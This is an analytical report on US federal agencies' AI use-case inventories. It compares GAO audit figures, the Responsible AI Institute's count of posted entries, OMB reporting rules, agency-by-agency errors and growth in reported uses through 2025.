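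OMB also narrowed the grounds for secrecy in 2024. It tied the national security exclusion to a definition in federal statute and required a legal reason for withholding any other use from the public. Agencies may not withhold a use to avoid embarrassment, and OMB told them to include a use when in doubt. OMB kept these rules in its 2025 instructions.

Both sets of instructions keep the five-part 2019 definition, so agencies must still judge what counts as a human-like or cognitive task. It also remains unclear which research they must list. Under the 2025 rules, a NOAA study of forecasting methods is exempt if it is applied research, but NOAA must list it if it aims to develop a particular forecasting tool for the agency's own use. Many such studies could fit both descriptions.

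The rules also do not fully settle what counts as one use case. They define it as a "specific scenario" in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI. In 2022 NOAA listed its image analysis toolkit, VIAME, as one entry and gave separate entries to several projects that used it. It also listed its machine learning rainfall outlook twice, once for days one to three and once for days four to seven. Under the definition, an agency could defend either combining or separating such entries.

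It is also still hard to tell why a sub-agency is missing from a department's list. An agency that uses no AI must now post a notice, but a department that has a list does not have to name the sub-agencies that reported no AI use. A reader who found no Census Bureau entries in Commerce's list would not know whether the Bureau had reported no AI use or had not replied.

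## How many uses of AI did the first inventories contain?

Agencies reported 1,241 uses of AI to OMB in the first round and marked 888 of them as fit to publish, according to a GAO audit that ran from April 2022 to December 2023. The Responsible AI Institute found only 337 entries on agencies' websites in spring 2023. Agencies said that only 228 of the 1,241 uses were in production, so none of these totals is a count of working systems.

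GAO examined 23 of the 24 CFO Act agencies, leaving out the Defense Department. It read both the public inventories and the nonpublic ones that agencies had sent to OMB. Twenty agencies had reported uses. HUD and the Small Business Administration (SBA) reported none. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, though exempt, told GAO that it had no uses either.

### Agency by agency

| Agency | Reported to OMB | Public, by GAO's rule | Not disclosed |
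|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 390 | 375 | 15 |
| Commerce | 285 | 266 | 19 |
| Energy | 117 | 0 | 117 |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | 87 | 52 | 35 |
| State | 71 | 10 | 61 |
| Interior | 65 | 43 | 22 |
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | 40 | 21 | 19 |
| USAID | 37 | 30 | 7 |
| Agriculture | 36 | 23 | 13 |
| Treasury | 25 | 17 | 8 |
| Homeland Security (DHS) | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Transportation | 20 | 6 | 14 |
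| General Services Administration | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Labor | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Social Security Administration | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Justice | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Office of Personnel Management | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Education | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1,241** | **888** | **353** |

NASA and Commerce together reported 675 uses, or 54 percent of the total. The median across the 20 agencies was 23. If NASA and Commerce had each reported 23, the total would have been 612, about half the actual number.

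The total therefore depends heavily on how two agencies compiled their lists. NASA collected entries through its own web tool and told GAO that it relied on its AI practitioners "to report faithfully on their activities". It also said that several projects might share one AI application, so more than one entry may refer to the same software.

GAO sorted the entries by field, using agencies' descriptions. Science accounted for 626 entries (50 percent) and internal management for 225 (18 percent). Health care had 81, and national security, defense and law enforcement together had another 81. Only eight concerned financial services. Two science-heavy agencies supplied more than half the entries, so this breakdown is a poor guide to the typical agency.

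### What GAO meant by "public"

GAO counted a use as public if the agency had explicitly marked it as releasable. It counted 353 uses as undisclosed because agencies had either asked to withhold them or left the question blank.

The Department of Energy accounts for a third of them. Under GAO's rule, none of its 117 uses counted as public, although the department had posted 45 uses on its website in 2022. In its reply to GAO, the department promised to add the life cycle stage and releasability of its uses, so it had probably left the releasability field blank.

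Comparing agencies' markings with the lists they posted in 2022 gives odd results in both directions:

| Agency | Reported to OMB | Marked releasable | Posted in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | 285 | 266 | 49 |
| Energy | 117 | 0 | 45 |
| Interior | 65 | 43 | 65 |
| Social Security Administration | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Interior and Social Security posted as many entries as they had reported, although they had marked only some of them releasable. Commerce posted fewer than one in five of the entries it had marked releasable. The number of entries the public could read may therefore have been higher or lower than 888.

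It is unclear why Commerce posted so few entries. It may have removed research projects before posting, since GAO found research in its submission, but the posted list still included several entries that look like research. Some of its sub-agencies may not have cleared their entries for publication in time. Commerce may also have added entries to its submission after posting the list in September 2022.

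Internal and public lists still differed in later years. An audit by DHS's inspector general found 66 uses on the department's internal inventory that DHS had left off its public one without formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*.

### From 888 to 337

The Responsible AI Institute's reviewer built a database from the inventories that agencies had posted, so the count excludes uses reported only to OMB. The count is 551 lower than GAO's public figure and 904 lower than the full total.

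Commerce accounts for much of the shortfall, because 217 of its entries were marked releasable but not posted. NASA probably accounts for much of the rest. It had 375 releasable entries, more than the Institute's entire database, so the database cannot have contained them all. Either NASA had posted a much shorter list or the reviewer had missed some or all of it. It is quite possible that the reviewer missed it, because AI.gov apparently did not link to NASA's list until August 2023.

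Late inventories matter less to the count. Treasury's public inventory is dated May 2023, probably too late for the Institute to include, but the department had only 17 releasable uses.

USAID reported 37 uses to OMB and marked 30 of them releasable, but told GAO that it had identified none it should make public. The Institute also found none on USAID's website. GAO still included the 30 in its public total because it counted the uses marked releasable on the forms.

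### Why did NSF report six uses after announcing none?

NSF had told the public that it had no relevant AI uses, yet it reported six to OMB. It could have posted its statement before identifying those uses. GAO's figures for fiscal year 2022 seem to include late submissions. For example, the total includes Education's one use, although the department did not finish its first inventory until February 2023.

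But NSF gave GAO a different explanation, saying that all six uses were "only for internal use". That suggests NSF thought the publication requirement covered only AI that the public encounters. The order does not exempt internal uses. NSF may have given a valid reason on the form for withholding the six, but a statement that it had no relevant uses would still mislead an ordinary reader.

GAO didn't criticize NSF for this. It recorded the publication requirement as not applicable to NSF or USAID and named NSF among the five agencies that supplied complete information for every use.

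### Errors in the lists

GAO found gaps or inaccuracies in 15 of the 20 inventories. The five without such problems came from Education, Justice, NSF, the Office of Personnel Management and Social Security. Together they contained 19 entries, or 1.5 percent of the national count. The rest came from inventories with gaps or inaccuracies, although the entries themselves were not necessarily wrong.

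| Problem | Entries affected | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| No life cycle stage given | 346 | Among 13 that omitted required information |
| Stage not on the form | 151 | 9 |
| Research that GAO considered exempt | 277 | 9 |
| Later judged not to be AI | 15 at State; no figure for DHS | 2 |
| Duplicates | Includes 8 with matching names and summaries | 4 |

USAID told GAO that its research entries were due to a staff oversight and that it had gathered its first inventory through emails and interviews. The State Department said it had included research projects because it expected them to move into use. VA defended its "FDA approved" entry by saying that OMB had accepted the submission.

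VA also cited a scenario in the guidance to object to GAO's draft, which had treated VA's research entries as errors. GAO agreed that agencies could list research that had produced something for the agency, such as a research paper, or that they had deployed or planned to deploy. It then stopped treating VA's research entries as errors.

That concession makes the remaining 277 somewhat less certain. Commerce is one of the nine agencies in that group, and its entry citing a forecasting paper could belong in the inventory under the exception GAO accepted for VA. The 277 is better read as GAO's estimate than as a count of clear mistakes.

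### Can the errors be subtracted?

Removing the 277 research entries from 1,241 leaves 964, a reasonable adjusted total under GAO's reading of the research exclusion.

Subtracting more entries risks counting some twice, because one entry can have several faults. Removing State's 15 non-AI entries would give 949, but State also reported research, and some of the 15 may already be among the 277 research entries subtracted, so the correct figure could be anywhere from 949 to 964. The same problem affects Commerce, NASA and USAID, which had both research entries and duplicates. The eight matching entries might also be four pairs, in which case only four are surplus.

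Other errors give no reason to remove an entry. A chatbot is still a use of AI even if its entry doesn't say how long it had been running. Subtracting every figure in the table would leave 444, which would not be a count of anything. The figure of 964 is also not a minimum for the government's actual AI uses, since agencies left out some systems they were known to run.

### How many were in use?

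Agencies reported 228 uses in production, which GAO rounded to "about 200". Agencies reported that 48 of these had been running for less than six months, 57 for less than a year and 123 for more than a year. They listed another 516 uses as planned.

GAO's summary states that most uses were in the planning phase. The 516 uses in that phase were a majority (69 percent) of the 744 entries with a valid stage, but only 42 percent of all 1,241.

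Some of the other 497 entries, which had no stage or an unlisted one, may also have described working systems. VA's "FDA approved" system plausibly did. If all 497 did, 725 systems would have been in use. The share in use was therefore between 18 and 58 percent, assuming agencies classified the rest correctly. The upper end is unlikely, because some of the unlisted stages described early research.

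### What the Institute found in the posted lists

The Institute's reviewer also classified the 337 posted entries by type of AI, purpose and effect on the public. Natural language processing, which analyzes or produces human language, was the most common type. The General Services Administration, for example, used it to identify which comments on USA.gov analysts should read. Facial recognition was rare and was used mainly to protect government property.

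The reviewer assigned each entry one of nine main purposes. Twenty-three percent of the entries were for prediction, including an Agriculture Department model that forecasts grasshopper outbreaks. Another 17.8 percent were for monitoring or detection, including Justice Department software that looks for documents protected by attorney-client privilege.

By the same reviewer's judgment, 21 percent of the uses directly affected the public. If the data came from individuals, even anonymously, the reviewer recorded at least an indirect effect. The reviewer also decided that a Department of Energy project to protect industrial control systems affected the public, because an attack on infrastructure could harm civilians, though someone else might have classified it differently. Where an inventory did not name the type of AI, the reviewer inferred it from the description or marked it as unclear.

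The Institute attributes "most" of the uses with a direct effect to VA, which is hard to match with GAO's figures. About 71 uses (21 percent of 337) had a direct effect, so a majority would be at least 36. VA reported only 40 uses to OMB and marked 21 of them releasable. Either VA posted nearly all of its uses and almost all of those affected the public directly, or "most" means only that VA had more such uses than any other agency.

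The Institute also concludes that agencies tend to use AI where it poses no risk of direct harm to the public. The posted lists are weak evidence for that, because agencies could leave out sensitive uses and DHS omitted its facial recognition system for travelers.

### GAO's recommendations

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Fifteen of the recommendations were for the agencies with flawed inventories to add the missing information and follow the instructions. Ten of those agencies agreed: Agriculture, Commerce, Energy, HHS, DHS, Interior, Transportation, VA, EPA and the General Services Administration. NASA agreed in part, warning that some information might not exist. Labor, State, Treasury and USAID took no position, though all four described changes they had made or planned.

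GAO made ten more recommendations about agencies' plans to bring their AI into line with the order or retire it. Ten of the 20 agencies with inventories had such a plan, EPA and NASA had partial ones, and eight had none. Commerce and Interior told GAO that all their uses already complied, but GAO still recommended that they produce plans.

GAO's status page, last updated in August 2024, lists four recommendations as closed and 31 as open, including all 25 about inventories and compliance plans. Some agencies had tried to close theirs. DHS and VA sent GAO their 2023 inventories, but GAO found that both still lacked required information. Transportation sent one based on an earlier year's instructions. EPA said it had updated its inventory but did not provide a copy.

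At least one of these entries is probably out of date. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that GAO had reviewed DHS's January 2026 inventory and found that it contained the required information. GAO's February finding concerned whether DHS had filled in the fields, not whether its systems worked well.

### Comparison with later years

Agencies' public inventories contained more than 1,700 uses in 2024 and more than 3,600 in 2025. The 2025 total is more than ten times the Institute's count of 337 and not quite three times GAO's count of 1,241. Neither count is a good baseline, because the Institute's omits much of what agencies had reported and GAO's includes entries that the public never saw.

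Mixing the two kinds of total can make growth look like decline. AI.gov's combined public file had just over 700 entries in September 2023. Someone who compared that with GAO's 1,241 would wrongly conclude that federal AI use had fallen by about two-fifths.

A later GAO review allows a cleaner comparison because it covered the same 11 agencies in 2023 and 2024. Their reported uses rose from 571 to 1,110. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, rose from 32 to 282 and accounted for 46 percent of the increase. Other uses grew by 54 percent, from 539 to 828.

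Some of that increase was surely real, because generative AI tools were spreading quickly. But OMB's 2024 rules also widened what agencies had to report. An agency that had left out an off-the-shelf chatbot in 2023, for example, now had to list it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) says agencies "reportedly more than doubled their use" of AI from 2023 to 2024. If that statement is based on inventory counts, it counts existing uses that agencies newly had to report as new ones.

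Better reporting also contributed. Energy told FedScoop that "enhanced" guidance helped it produce a larger and more accurate inventory in the second year. VA told GAO it had identified significantly more uses in 2023. More agencies also took part, including small ones and independent regulators.

SBA shows how loosely the counts can follow actual use. In 2024 Senator Joni Ernst wrote to ask why it had not reported AI that it had publicly acknowledged using, according to ExecutiveGov. MeriTalk reports that GAO found SBA had published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, so GAO evidently did not count the May 2023 document that listed no uses. SBA's first inventory, published in March 2026, listed seven uses, all of which officials described as far from full implementation. The increase from zero to seven therefore does not show that SBA was running more AI than before.

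The jump from 2024 to 2025 is stronger evidence of growth. OMB had already made its largest changes to the rules, and in 2025 it let agencies report everyday uses collectively, which would have lowered the count. The count still doubled, which is hard to attribute mainly to the instructions, although agencies were still finding uses they had missed. In a 2026 review of the Internal Revenue Service, GAO recommended quality checks on inventory entries and clearer internal messages so that staff would report every use. The IRS agreed to both recommendations.
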